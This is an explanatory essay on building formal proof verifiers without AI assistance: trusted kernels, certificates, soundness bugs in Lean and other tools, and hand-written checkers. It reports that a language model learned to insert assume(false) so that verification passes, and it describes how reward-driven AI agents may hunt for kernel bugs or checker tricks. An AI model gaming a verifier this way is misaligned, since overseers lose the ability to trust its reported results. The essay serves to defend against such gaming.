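# Whether humans can build formal verifiers without AI assistance

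## What a formal verifier is and what has to be trusted

A formal verifier is a program that accepts a claim only when the claim comes with a proof the program can check. The claim may be a mathematical theorem or a statement about an engineered system, such as that a compiler never changes the meaning of the code it translates. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, wrote early on that computers can check both proofs of new theorems and proofs that engineering systems and programs meet their specifications, in a passage reprinted in *History of Interactive Theorem Proving*. He expected that combining proof checking with heuristics for finding proofs would let mathematicians try out ideas that were still vague.

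Interest in these programs has grown because AI systems now produce arguments and code faster than people can read them. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) proposes that a person read the short statement to be proved and a deterministic program check the long proof. If that works, people can rely on a result from a system more capable than any human referee. But AI systems also write a growing share of the proofs, definitions and tools around these programs, and a check provides little assurance if the system being checked helped build the checker. It therefore matters whether people could still build a verifier without AI, and how much of it they would have to build that way.

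### Statements, proofs and axioms

A formal statement is a sentence in an artificial language with fixed grammar and meaning, so a program can interpret it unambiguously. A formal proof starts from axioms, the statements its author takes as given, and reaches the statement being proved through steps that each apply one of a small set of inference rules.

The Dutch mathematician N.G. de Bruijn conceived Automath in 1968. Geuvers and Nederpelt (2022), in *Characteristics of de Bruijn's early proof checker Automath*, call it the first theorem prover that actually worked. Each line of an Automath text makes an assumption, defines a name, or states a postulate. Proofs are also written as definitions. The author names an expression, and the label at the end of the line is the theorem that the expression proves. A reader can find what the text takes for granted by picking out the postulates. L.S.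 van Benthem Jutting's Automath translation of Edmund Landau's textbook on the foundations of analysis has more than a thousand lines, 26 of which are postulates.

Most formal proofs today come from a proof assistant such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq (formerly Coq), a large program that gives people or AI systems a lot of mechanical help with writing proofs. Much of this help comes from tactics, small programs that try to fill in the steps. A part of the proof assistant called the kernel checks the proofs. The proof assistant also has a growing library of definitions and theorems that later authors build on. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* describes a workshop in June 2025 at which 57 early-career researchers helped to finish a formal proof of the prime number theorem, which describes how primes become rarer among larger numbers. Anyone can use the lemmas they added to Lean's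 library. Definitions, including bad ones, spread in the same way.

When the subject is a program, the formal statement is a specification. A specification for a sorting routine has to say that the output is in ascending order and that it contains the same items as the input. If the author leaves out the second requirement, a routine that always returns an empty list satisfies the specification, and no proof checker will detect the omission.

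### Three things people call a verifier

The narrowest kind of formal verifier is the proof checker, which accepts or rejects a finished formal proof but does not search for proofs. Lean's kernel is a proof checker.

Verus, an automatic verifier for programs written in the language Rust, works differently. It translates a program and its specification into a series of logical queries for z3, a solver that Leonardo de Moura wrote before he created Lean. Roughly, each query asks whether anything could violate the specification at some point in the program. If z3 returns "unsatisfiable" every time, Verus accepts the program. A "satisfiable" answer can come with an example that anyone can test, but the "unsatisfiable" answers come with no proof to check. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) points out that the verdict therefore depends on the solver and the translation, two large code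 bases that change quickly, and that z3 alone has had dozens of soundness bugs, errors that can let a false claim through. The programmer's own assumptions have to be trusted too. Verus' *Assumptions and trusted components* lists several ways to make the tool accept a claim without proof, the plainest of which is a line that begins with `assume`.

"Verification" can also refer to a whole project, such as seL4, an operating system kernel whose developers proved that its code does exactly what its specification requires. (Here "kernel" means the core of an operating system, not the part of a proof assistant that checks proofs.) According to Paulson (2025), in *50 years of proof assistants*, the Isabelle proofs behind the seL4 family of software run to a million lines. A user of seL4 has to trust that Isabelle's kernel checked those proofs correctly and that the specification correctly describes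 what an operating system should do.

So the project depends on the proof checker, while Verus ordinarily has none. Verus users could take less on trust if z3 produced evidence, called a certificate, with each answer. The simplest kind of certificate shows why a checker can be much smaller than the program whose work it checks.

### Why checking is easier than finding

Take two unknowns, x and y, each either true or false, and four conditions, which logicians call clauses:

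1. x or y
2. x or not-y
3. not-x or y
4. not-x or not-y

No choice of values satisfies all four clauses. With two unknowns, a person can check this by trying the four combinations. With a hundred unknowns there are more than 10^30 combinations, and SAT solvers, the programs that determine whether a set of clauses can be satisfied, need elaborate search methods. Checking a proof of the answer is much less work than searching for it. Philipp gives a two-step refutation in which each step includes a hint, a list of the earlier clauses in the order they should be used.

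Step 5 adds the clause "x", with the hint 1, 2. The checker first assumes that x is false. By clause 1, y must then be true. Clause 2 requires x to be true or y to be false, and neither holds. The assumption is therefore wrong, and the checker stores "x" as clause 5.

Step 6 adds the empty clause, with the hint 5, 3, 4. An empty clause cannot be satisfied, so deriving it shows that the original conditions contradict one another. Clause 5 makes x true, clause 3 then makes y true, and clause 4 requires one of the two to be false. The checker made no assumption this time, so the contradiction comes from the four original conditions.

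At no point does the checker choose anything. It looks up the clause that comes next in the hint, crosses out whatever is already false, and confirms that exactly one possibility remains, or none at the end. A wrong hint does no harm. If step 5 came with the hint 1, 3, the checker would get y from clause 1, find clause 3 already satisfied, and reject the step. In the file format, with x written as 1 and y as 2, the whole proof is two lines:

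`5 1 0 1 2 0`
`6 0 5 3 4 0`

The first number labels the new clause, the numbers after it, up to the first zero, are the clause's contents, and the remaining numbers, up to the closing zero, are the hint.

*Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues, 2016) introduced this format, called LRAT, short for linear resolution asymmetric tautology. At the time, solvers mostly produced proofs in an older format, DRAT, which has no hints, so a checker had to find the useful clauses itself and might work through thousands of forced values to confirm a single step. With LRAT, a fast program that nobody needs to trust reads the solver's proof, finds the useful clauses and writes down the hints, and a simple program then checks the result. LRAT also allows steps whose new clause does not follow from the earlier ones, provided that adding it cannot make a satisfiable set of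 clauses unsatisfiable, and hints cover those steps too. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues wrote the simple program once in Coq and once in another prover, ACL2. They proved that whenever the Coq version accepts, the clauses are unsatisfiable, whatever hints it received, even if the program that wrote them was buggy or malicious.

A proof can be easy to check and still be long. Paulson (2021), in *Partial answers to some old questions about proof assistants*, cautioned that a certificate is not guaranteed to be concise or quick to check, though checking it should at least take less time than repeating the original verification. The checking program can stay small even when the proof is enormous, and the program's size matters more than the proof's to anyone who has to write the program by hand.

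### Keeping the trusted part small

Proof assistants have two established ways of confining trust to a small program. One is the de Bruijn criterion. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, uses Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk's definition, under which a proof assistant meets the criterion if a small independent program can check its proofs. For this, the system stores each proof in full, down to the individual inference rules. Someone who completely distrusts the system can then write their own checker, and has to trust only that checker and the logic. Rocq and Lean both store proofs this way, and Lean (2026) lists independent checkers such as nanoda, in Rust, and lean4lean, in Lean, alongside the reference kernel in C++.

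The other approach began with a shortage of memory. Robin Milner's first system, at Stanford in 1972, ran on a machine that could address little more than one megabyte, and stored proofs kept filling it. For its successor, Edinburgh LCF, he decided to keep the theorems and discard the proofs. A theorem without its proof looks the same as a sentence somebody made up, so he used the programming language to ensure that every theorem had been derived by the rules of the logic. Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel (2019), in *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL*, explain how he made "theorem" an abstract type, a kind of data that only a fixed set of functions can create, and made those functions the inference rules of the logic. One such function might take the theorem "if A then B" and the theorem "A" and return the theorem "B". Other code can call these functions but cannot produce a theorem any other way, because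 the language's type checker rejects any program that tries. Even tactics are outside the kernel, so a faulty one may fail to produce the intended theorem, but this only wastes the user's time.

Isabelle and the HOL family of proof assistants still follow this design. The protected core can be tiny. *A Survey on Theorem Provers in Formal Methods* (2019) puts HOL Light's kernel at several hundred lines of code, while Paulson and colleagues measured the whole HOL Light distribution, probably mostly library, at 84 megabytes. Some well-known provers, such as ACL2, have no such kernel.

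Stored proofs have a practical advantage for someone who wants to keep AI out of the check. The proof can come from anywhere, including a proof assistant full of AI-written code, and a hand-written program can recheck it years later. An LCF system leaves no proof for an outsider to check unless its developers add a way to record the steps, so a sceptic has to trust the kernel that was running at the time and its compiler. Paulson, who built Isabelle, complains that people who insist on stored proofs show "a feeling of moral superiority". His complaint is fair for everyday mathematics, and both designs have worked well.

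### Why one soundness bug is enough

A mistake in a tactic cannot make a false theorem pass because the kernel still checks what the tactic produces, as Lean's manual notes. A mistake in the kernel is far worse because it can make every statement provable. Suppose a bug lets the kernel accept 0 = 1. Valid steps also prove that 0 is not 1, so the kernel now accepts both a statement P and its negation. P implies "P or Q" for any Q, and since not-P rules out P, Q must hold. Q could be Fermat's Last Theorem or the claim that a certain program never leaks a password, and the proof takes only a few lines once someone knows how to use the bug. Naskrecki's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* adds that inconsistent axioms have the same effect even when the software has no bugs.

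Philipp cites a project in which a language model learned to write `assume(false)` into the programs it was supposed to verify. This is a permitted command rather than a bug, but the logic above still applies, because once a program contains a false assumption, every later check succeeds.

How much a kernel bug matters depends on who is writing the proofs. A mathematician making an honest attempt to prove a true theorem will seldom hit one by accident, and the theorem will usually be true anyway. But an AI agent rewarded for passing the verifier has, as Philipp argues, a strong incentive to look for one. Lean's developers make the same distinction in their manual, where they separate honest proof attempts from malicious ones and group unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the malicious. They have reason to be cautious, since a soundness bug was found in Lean's own kernel in 2026.

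### Is the checker right, and is the statement?

When a kernel accepts a proof, one remaining question is whether the checker is correct. *Trust*, by ammkrn, reproduces a list by Mario Carneiro, a contributor to Lean, of what a Lean user relies on. The list includes the soundness of the logic, the component that converts what the user typed into the kernel's language, the operating system, the firmware and the hardware. Anyone who wants to run the verified program must also trust the Lean compiler and a C compiler.

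A second, separately written checker reduces what has to be trusted, because a false proof would have to exploit a fault in both programs. The strictest procedure in the Lean manual, which Lean's developers reserve for cases such as prize competitions and "unaligned AI", relies on this. A person writes the statement to be proved in a trusted environment. A tool named comparator then builds the submitted proof in isolation, replays it through Lean's kernel, an outside checker or both, and confirms that it proves the statement the person wrote. The developers list remaining risks, including a bug common to all the checkers, a hole in the isolation, and a human mistake in the statement.

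That mistake belongs to the second question, whether the statement means what its author intended. Paulson is more concerned about this than about any fault in the software, and thinks it is more serious for real-world systems than for mathematics, where most of the definitions already exist. He complains most about computer security, where in his experience researchers have often formalised protocols in a dubious way that favours the result they wanted. Philipp, whose AI agents write every line of code and proof, has a person review each specification and then blocks the agents from changing it. He concedes that this protects wrong specifications as much as right ones.

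Miranda is more hopeful, because reading a statement takes far less work than reading a proof. His example is Fermat's Last Theorem, whose proof fills hundreds of pages but whose statement fits on a line. That line is easy to read because it mentions only whole numbers and powers, whereas a claim about an operating system or an AI system's behaviour would rest on pages of definitions, many of them from a library written by somebody else or by an AI system. Small slips are enough to cause misformalization, in which a formal statement differs in meaning from the informal one. For example, if an author adds to Fermat's theorem the impossible condition that the exponent is both above 2 and below 2, the theorem becomes trivial to prove, and the kernel correctly accepts the proof. Lean has a command that prints every axiom a proof depends on, which catches a hidden postulate or an unfinished proof,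 but neither this command nor additional checkers would reveal the impossible condition.

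## Deciding which parts must be free of AI

Additional checkers can catch a bad proof but not a badly worded statement, so it matters whether an AI system wrote the proof or the statement. Keeping AI out of every part of a verifier would take a great deal of work, and for some parts it would achieve nothing. An AI-written part is harmless if its errors cannot let a false claim pass, or if something people already trust rechecks everything it produces.

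| Component | Could an error let a false claim pass? | Can another part recheck its output? | Does it need trust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic (axioms and inference rules) | Yes, if the rules contradict each other | No, every checker for the same logic has the same flaw | Yes |
| Kernel | Yes | Partly, with an independent checker | Yes |
| Parser and printer | Yes, if a person reads one statement and the kernel checks another | Partly, with a second parser | Yes |
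| Compiler | Yes, if it changes what the kernel does | Partly, with a checker built by a different compiler | Yes |
| Specification | Yes | No, only people can judge whether it says what they meant | Yes |
| Library definitions | Yes, if the statement uses them | No, for the same reason | Yes |
| Proofs | No, if the kernel checks them | Yes, the kernel does this | No |
| Proof-search tools | No, if they output a proof or certificate | Yes, the kernel or a certificate checker does this | No |
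| Tests and reviews | Only if people rely on them instead of a proof | A reported fault, yes; a clean result, no | Only as far as people rely on a clean result |

### Proofs and search tools

An AI system can write all of a project's proofs, which are often the bulk of the project. It can also write the tactics, since the kernel checks what they produce. But ammkrn cautions that this is fully true only if someone exports the finished proof and checks it separately. A Lean proof usually arrives as a script, and building the script runs its tactics, which Lean's manual warns can do anything on the machine. A malicious script could replace the program that is about to check it. The safe course is to build the script in isolation, as comparator does, or on a different computer, and carry over only the finished proof.

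The checker also needs a statement of the theorem it should look for. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) describes a bug, found by a DeepSeek model, in which a proof using an ordinary tactic caused Lean to leave the theorem out of its records. lean4checker, which replays stored proofs through the kernel, would not have exposed the bug, because the theorem's proof was not stored. Comparator, which compares the result with a separately written statement, would expose it. Rute worries that AI systems trained by trial and error will find many such tricks and learn to repeat them.

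A search tool doesn't have to be trusted if it outputs evidence that can be checked. z3 gives Verus no such evidence when it answers "unsatisfiable", so z3 stays in the trusted base. Some Lean tactics create a similar problem by running compiled code to settle a long calculation and recording the result as an axiom. External checkers can't confirm the result because they have no access to Lean's compiler, so anyone who accepts the proof also has to trust the compiler. Lean's command for listing a proof's axioms shows whether the proof relies on such a result.

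### Kernels, parsers and compilers

An independent checker protects against many kernel bugs, but not all. On 28 July 2026, Lean's developers fixed a bug that let the kernel accept a proof of any statement, even when users followed the strict procedure with the comparator tool. The independent checker nanoda did not have this bug. But according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), Ramana Kumar, who discovered the bug, demonstrated that a single proof could exploit both it and an unrelated bug in nanoda. Two checkers with different bugs can therefore accept the same false proof, so developers who write a second checker still need to get the first one right.

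Parsers and printers are easy to overlook because they take no part in the logic. In Rute's example, one line of Lean redefines the plus sign for whole numbers as multiplication. The next line states that 1 + 0 = 0, and Lean proves it because 1 times 0 is 0. The build succeeds, lean4checker reports no errors, the list of axioms shows nothing unusual, and Lean still prints the theorem as 1 + 0 = 0. The kernel correctly checked the statement it received, but a person reading the screen would think it had proved a different one.

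A checker can misread numbers too. Philipp reports that drat-trim, a widely used checker for SAT proofs, treats a number with a leading zero as octal (base 8), so it reads "-010" as -8. If one clause requires unknown 8 to be true and another, written with "-010", requires unknown 10 to be false, drat-trim wrongly accepts a one-line proof that nothing satisfies both. A checker can also print the wrong verdict. As a test, Philipp's project deliberately swapped two exit commands in its own checker. The altered program still passed verification, although it printed "verified" for every proof it rejected. The project has since extended the verification to cover those commands.

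The compiler turns the kernel's source code into the program that runs, so a compiler bug can make that program wrong even if the source code is correct. In the discussion that Rute started, Niels Voss argued that Lean's compiler is much more complicated than its kernel and far more likely to have bugs. Code that ships with a language is also a risk. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) includes a screenshot of Lean's blue check marks beside a nonsensical proof. The kernel's logic was sound, but a low-level function for extracting substrings had a bug. One defence is to build two checkers with unrelated compilers, as Philipp does, so that a bug in one compiler affects only one checker.

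There is no comparable defence for the logic, the specification or the definitions. People can prove that a logic is consistent, but only by assuming something at least as strong. They can check a specification only against what somebody had in mind. Library definitions are a slightly smaller problem, because the statement's meaning depends only on the definitions it uses, directly or through other definitions, and not on those that appear only in the proof.

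### Degrees of AI involvement

A component is AI-free if no AI system wrote, changed or selected it. In practice, involvement comes in degrees:

- No AI at all, including in the compiler, the editor and the other tools.
- People write the component, using tools that contain AI-written code.
- People write the component and an AI system reviews it.
- An AI system writes the component and people review it.
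- An AI system writes the component and a program checks it, without anyone reading it.

Machine-checking an AI-written proof is as good as avoiding AI altogether, but this doesn't work for a specification, because no program can check it against its author's intentions. In Philipp's project, the human reviewer has to read about 5,000 lines of specifications and their counterparts in the Rust checkers, out of more than 130,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust that the agents wrote. Some of the trusted parsers also have no human reader, which is harder to defend. Philipp relies on second implementations and tests for these, but one parser had no second implementation. When a reviewer introduced 18 targeted faults into it, the agents' original tests missed 15, three of which could have led to false verdicts.

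Machine checking also covers only what the specification mentions. Philipp's specification for the SAT checker requires it to accept a proof only if the clauses are unsatisfiable. People might not want to run a checker that rejected valid proofs whenever the input contained a hidden trigger, or one that copied its input to an extra output channel, but he points out that both would meet this requirement.

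A rule that treats AI-built editors and AI-written compilers alike will be too strict about editors or too lax about compilers. Someone who types a kernel into an AI-built editor can read the file afterwards, on paper if necessary, but anyone who compiles it with an AI-written compiler runs machine code that hardly anyone ever reads.

Avoiding AI in the tools as well has become very hard, judging by what software companies report. Anthropic, the developer of the AI system Claude, told investors that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the prospectus does not define a contribution and that the figure comes from internal records. Claude also reviews code there. In June the company's figure was more than 80% of new production code (Ghosh, 2026,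 *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic*). But in January the head of Claude Code, Boris Cherny, had already said publicly that the company-wide share was "pretty much 100%" (Nolan, 2026). The higher figure in January suggests that people were counting different things.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, with engineers approving the result, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). The share was 25% in 2024, according to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*. Pichai has since said in an interview that the percentage no longer means much because AI influences nearly every line, as reported in Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'*. Companies that build AI probably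 generate more of their code with it than most others do. DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* gives a preliminary average of 51.9% for the organisations it measured in the second quarter of 2026, though DX is a vendor and the data comes from its own customers.

None of these figures is specific to compilers or proof assistants, and all of them are about new code, not the older code that most systems still contain. But a line of code doesn't show who wrote it, so anyone who wants a current compiler or operating system without AI-written code would have to trace the origin of every recent change, and the developers may not have kept records.

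### Borderline cases

The Lean kernel bug of July 2026 came close to a case in which an AI system finds a bug and a person writes the patch. According to the developers' account, quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kumar used AI assistance to produce a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and published it. Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction. The developers pushed a fix an hour after his report, and Joachim Breitner reviewed it. A week earlier, they had fixed another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026).

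If a person writes such a patch unaided, the kernel can still count as AI-free. Nobody has to trust the AI system that found the bug, because anyone can run the short proof and see the kernel accept a contradiction. The AI system did influence which bug got fixed, but it would be absurd to leave a known bug in the kernel for that reason. The patch deserves more suspicion than the report, because if the developer copied a fix suggested in the report, an AI system has written part of the kernel. Developers are more tempted to do this when the fix is urgent, so a slower human review afterwards is a sensible precaution.

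An AI reviewer that fails to report a flaw is harder to deal with because, as with an "unsatisfiable" answer without a certificate, there is nothing to inspect. Reviews can find flaws that tests miss. One specification in Philipp's project failed four of its six reviews, while the project's validation tool reported full success every time. In the fourth round, the reviewer produced a false query that the system reported as validated and certified. If the reviewer had not reported this, the flaw might well have remained. A second review may miss whatever the first one missed, because Philipp's agents all use models from one family and he accepts that their errors are not independent.

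Still, the silence adds no flaw to human-written code. It does harm if people read the code less carefully because an AI system has already reviewed it. A workable rule is to investigate every fault an AI reviewer reports, but not to treat a clean review as evidence that the code is correct. This keeps the benefit that Trail of Bits got when GPT-5.6 found the string bug during the company's trial of a new code-review method. Tests need the same treatment. Philipp's project planted seven worthless tests, including one that compared a file with itself, and all seven passed the project's automatic checks until the project added a check for them.

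If an AI system recommends one of several sound designs and people write all the code, the result is not strictly AI-free. If people have established for themselves that every option is sound, the choice cannot make a false theorem provable on paper. But some designs are much easier to implement incorrectly. The Lean bug of 28 July, for example, was in the handling of nested inductive types, which allow definitions such as a tree whose branches form a list of further trees. Simpler logics do not build this feature into the kernel. An AI system that is good at finding kernel bugs could gain from recommending the more complicated design. People can largely avoid this problem by choosing a criterion before they ask, such as the shortest kernel that can express the claims they care about.

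The last case is a checker that people finished before AI coding tools existed. The two LRAT checkers that Cruz-Filipe and colleagues wrote in Coq and ACL2 are old enough to qualify, so nobody has to investigate whether AI helped write them. The source code of an original copy is AI-free, but compiling it on a current machine brings in newer tools, so the strictest degree would also require an old compiler and operating system. Old checkers can also have bugs. For example, drat-trim, presented in 2014, was still misreading leading zeros in 2026. Anyone who keeps an old copy to avoid AI also keeps its bugs and has to rewrite every later fix by hand.

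## Writing a small proof checker by hand

How much code a new checker needs depends mostly on its logic, because every rule has to be coded. Metamath has little more than one operation, substitution. HOL Light's version of higher-order logic has ten rules. Dependent type theory, the basis of Lean and Rocq, adds rules for declaring new kinds of data and for calculating inside proofs.

### Metamath

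Norman Megill designed Metamath so that a checker only has to replace variables with expressions and compare the results. The checker has no built-in rules of logic. Even the rule that "P" and "if P then Q" together give "Q" is an axiom in the file it checks. Raph Levien's Metamath checker, mmverify.py, is a few hundred lines of Python.

A demonstration file that comes with Metamath sets up a toy arithmetic and proves that t = t. The proof uses eight labels, each of which produces an expression once its conditions are met:

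| Label | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| tt | none | term t |
| tze | none | term 0 |
| tpl | term t, term r | term ( t + r ) |
| weq | term t, term r | wff t = r |
| wim | wff P, wff Q | wff ( P -> Q ) |
| a1 | term t, term r, term s | ⊢ ( t = r -> ( t = s -> r = s ) ) |
| a2 | term t | ⊢ ( t + 0 ) = t |
| mp | wff P, wff Q, ⊢ P, ⊢ ( P -> Q ) | ⊢ Q |

"Wff" stands for well-formed formula, an expression with the grammar of a statement, true or not. The sign ⊢ marks an expression that is an axiom or has a proof. The whole proof is a list of 34 labels:

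`tt tze tpl tt weq tt tt weq tt a2 tt tze tpl`
`tt weq tt tze tpl tt weq tt tt weq wim tt a2`
`tt tze tpl tt tt a1 mp mp`

The checker reads the labels from left to right and keeps a stack, a pile of expressions that grows and shrinks only at the top. For each label it does the following:

1. It counts the label's conditions and takes that many entries off the top of the stack.
2. It uses the entries in the "term" and "wff" positions to find out what each variable stands for, and rejects the proof if it finds a wff where there should be a term, or the reverse.
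3. It makes those replacements in the remaining conditions and compares them, symbol by symbol, with the remaining entries.
4. It confirms that the replacements respect any rule about which variables must stay separate.
5. It makes the same replacements in the label's result and puts that on the stack.

Here `tt` and `tze` put "term t" and "term 0" on the stack. `tpl` takes both off, so that its t stands for t and its r for 0, and puts back "term ( t + 0 )". After another `tt`, `weq` turns the top two entries into "wff ( t + 0 ) = t". The next three labels build "wff t = t", and then `tt a2` adds the first proved statement, "⊢ ( t + 0 ) = t". Most of what follows is grammar again. Just before the two final labels, the stack from bottom to top is:

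1. wff ( t + 0 ) = t
2. wff t = t
3. ⊢ ( t + 0 ) = t
4. wff ( t + 0 ) = t
5. wff ( ( t + 0 ) = t -> t = t )
6. ⊢ ( t + 0 ) = t
7. ⊢ ( ( t + 0 ) = t -> ( ( t + 0 ) = t -> t = t ) )

The label `mp` has four conditions, so the checker removes entries 4 to 7 from the stack. Entry 4 gives P and entry 5 gives Q. With those replacements, "⊢ P" is identical to entry 6 and "⊢ ( P -> Q )" to entry 7, so the checker puts Q on the stack as a proved statement: "⊢ ( ( t + 0 ) = t -> t = t )". The last `mp` uses this with entries 1 to 3 and leaves "⊢ t = t". The only remaining entry is the theorem, so the checker accepts the proof. If the `tt` before the second `a2` had been missing, the checker would have found a wff where `a2` requires a term and stopped.

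The toy arithmetic never needs the rule about separate variables, but set theory does. One of its axioms is "if P, then P for every x", which is safe only when P does not mention x. If an author could replace P with "x = 0", the axiom would mean that if x is 0, everything is 0. The axiom therefore requires that x and P have no variable in common, and the checker enforces this for whatever replaces them. If the replacements are y and "z = 0", the theorem being proved must declare that y and z stay separate too, since a later author might otherwise replace both with the same variable.

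Because the checker compares the same symbols that a person reads in the file, nobody can use a misleading printer to show one statement while proving another. But the file can still contain bad axioms. Definitions in Metamath are formally axioms, so the basic checker accepts even a contradictory one, and people have to review the definitions or check them with another program. Proofs are also long. *Formal proof* (2014) quotes Henri Poincaré, who asked how many equations a real theorem would need if it took 27 to establish that 1 is a number. The proof of t = t takes 34 steps, but a computer checks them instantly.

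### HOL Light

In higher-order logic, variables can stand for functions and properties as well as objects, and every expression has a type, such as "number" or "function from numbers to truth values". John Harrison's HOL Light implements this logic in the LCF style, with theorems as an abstract type. A commenter on Hacker News puts its kernel at about 500 lines in a single file, in line with the survey figure of several hundred. The kernel has ten rules, in which λx. t means the function that takes x to t:

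| Rule | Starting from | Gives |
|---|---|---|
| REFL | any expression t | t = t |
| TRANS | s = t and t = u | s = u |
| MK_COMB | f = g and x = y | f(x) = g(y) |
| ABS | s = t | (λx. s) = (λx. t), if no assumption is about x |
| BETA | a function λx. t and its own variable x | (λx. t)(x) = t |
| ASSUME | any statement p | p, on the assumption that p |
| EQ_MP | p = q and p | q |
| DEDUCT_ANTISYM_RULE | a proof of p that may assume q, and a proof of q that may assume p | p = q |
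| INST | a theorem with a variable in it | the theorem with an expression in the variable's place |
| INST_TYPE | a theorem with an unspecified type in it | the theorem for a particular type |

The kernel has no rule for turning s = t into t = s, so it has to be derived, in a way typical of how people work in such a system. REFL proves that the equality function equals itself. MK_COMB combines this with s = t to prove that the functions "equals s" and "equals t" are the same. A second use of MK_COMB applies both functions to s, which proves that the statement s = s is the same as the statement t = s. REFL proves s = s, and EQ_MP turns this into t = s. A programmer can package these steps as a function outside the kernel.

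Even "and", "or" and "for every" are definitions. "P holds for every x", for instance, means that P is the same function as the one that always returns "true". The kernel also has two operations for introducing new constants and new types. HOL Light adds three axioms for ordinary mathematics: functions that agree on every input are equal, one can choose an element from any non-empty collection, and an infinite type exists.

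### What dependent type theory adds

In Lean and Rocq, a statement is a type and a proof is an expression of that type, so checking a proof means working out the expression's type. Types can depend on values, such as the type of lists of length n. Paulson traces the logic to the mid-1990s, after inductive definitions were added to an earlier system, the calculus of constructions. Leonardo de Moura says nanoda, the independent Lean checker, has under 5,000 lines, roughly ten times as many as HOL Light's kernel. Lean's own kernel takes up a directory of C++ files, and Rocq's includes compiled evaluators for fast calculation.

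The extra size does not come from riskier mathematics. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) cites a 1997 paper in which Benjamin Werner translated standard set theory into this kind of logic, and a dialect of the logic back into set theory with extra axioms about very large infinite sets. Most mathematicians would accept those axioms without much worry, and the greater danger is in the code.

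Inductive types let an author define a kind of data by listing the ways to build it. For example, a natural number is either zero or the successor of a natural number. Before generating the matching principle of induction, the kernel must reject definitions that would lead to a contradiction. Suppose someone defines a type Bad whose elements each contain a proof that Bad has no elements. Any element of Bad would contain a proof that it can't exist, so Bad has no elements. But that proof can be used to build an element, which is a contradiction. The kernel prevents this by checking where the new type's name occurs in its own definition. It must do the same for types that refer to each other and for nested types. Nested types were the feature behind the Lean bug of 28 July 2026.

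A type is an object too, so it needs a type of its own, called a universe. The first version of Per Martin-Löf's type theory, in 1971, had a type of all types that included itself, and Jean-Yves Girard derived a contradiction from it. Later systems number their universes and put each one inside the next. People writing proofs usually leave the numbers as variables, so the kernel has to do a kind of algebra to confirm that no universe ends up inside itself.

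Definitional equality, the kernel's built-in test of whether two expressions are the same after calculation, is probably the hardest part to get right. It allows the kernel to check a proof of 2 + 2 = 4 by working out the sum. The test cannot cover every true equation, since no program can decide them all. Paulson (2026), in *Why not just use Lean?*, recalls that designers settled for a weaker test around 1990 to guarantee that checking would finish. As a result, the types T(N+1) and T(1+N) can differ even though N+1 and 1+N are equal, and the test is still slow.

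In practice, the check does not always finish either. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, and a thread in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* describes a definition of the base-2 logarithm on which the kernel kept unfolding an expression forever. An endless calculation is only a nuisance, but a mistake in the shortcuts programmers add to avoid one can let false proofs through.

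These features also interact. Lean's kernel went through a definition twice when generating its induction principle. Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* describes a case in which a calculation exposed a recursive argument on one pass but not the other. The principle and its calculation rule then used different numbers of inputs, which was enough to prove a contradiction. HOL Light's kernel has no code for either feature, so this mistake could not occur there.

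### The dispute over kernel size

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, written two days after Lean's developers fixed the July bug, Paulson (2026) argues that most of this machinery should never have been in the kernel. Isabelle and the HOL systems derive it from their few basic rules. To define the even numbers, for example, they take the smallest set that contains 0 and, with any number n, also contains n + 2. They prove within the logic that this set exists. For a recursive function, Isabelle requires a proof that every recursive call has a smaller argument, under some ordering with no infinite descent, and uses this to prove that the function exists. A bug in the code for any of this gives the user an error message instead of a definition. Paulson uses Bertrand Russell's phrase "honest toil" for this approach, in contrast to postulating what one wants, and admits that it is hard work.

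His critics reasonably reply that the kernel cannot simply run a function constructed from sets, because such a function is a collection of input-output pairs that provably exists. As a Hacker News commenter points out, HOL Light's kernel can evaluate only the BETA rule, so programmers have to build every longer calculation out of kernel steps. Lean and Rocq users want fast calculation and accept a larger kernel to get it. But people who want to check a few important claims with a program they have read in full can usually accept a slower check.

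Paulson also criticizes the practice of storing proofs for a second program to check. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel, and nanoda had accepted the false Collatz proof too. Two days later, de Moura answered in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that only a week-old copy of nanoda had accepted the proof, and that users with a current version would have been safe. An AI-assisted search then found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them.

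That is good evidence that a second checker is worth having, though not quite the case Paulson asked for, because these mistakes turned up in a deliberate search rather than in a false proof that someone had relied on. The value of a second checker depends largely on whether it is really separate from the first. Lean lists lean4lean among its independent checkers, but according to Lean's own page on lean4lean, it derives directly from the C++ kernel and probably has some of the same bugs. It did have the July bug. By October, de Moura (2026) had announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean came with four extra kernels and a command to run them all. But Claude wrote one of the new ones, and another is an AI translation of it, which leaves at most nanoda and lean4lean for anyone who wants human-written code.

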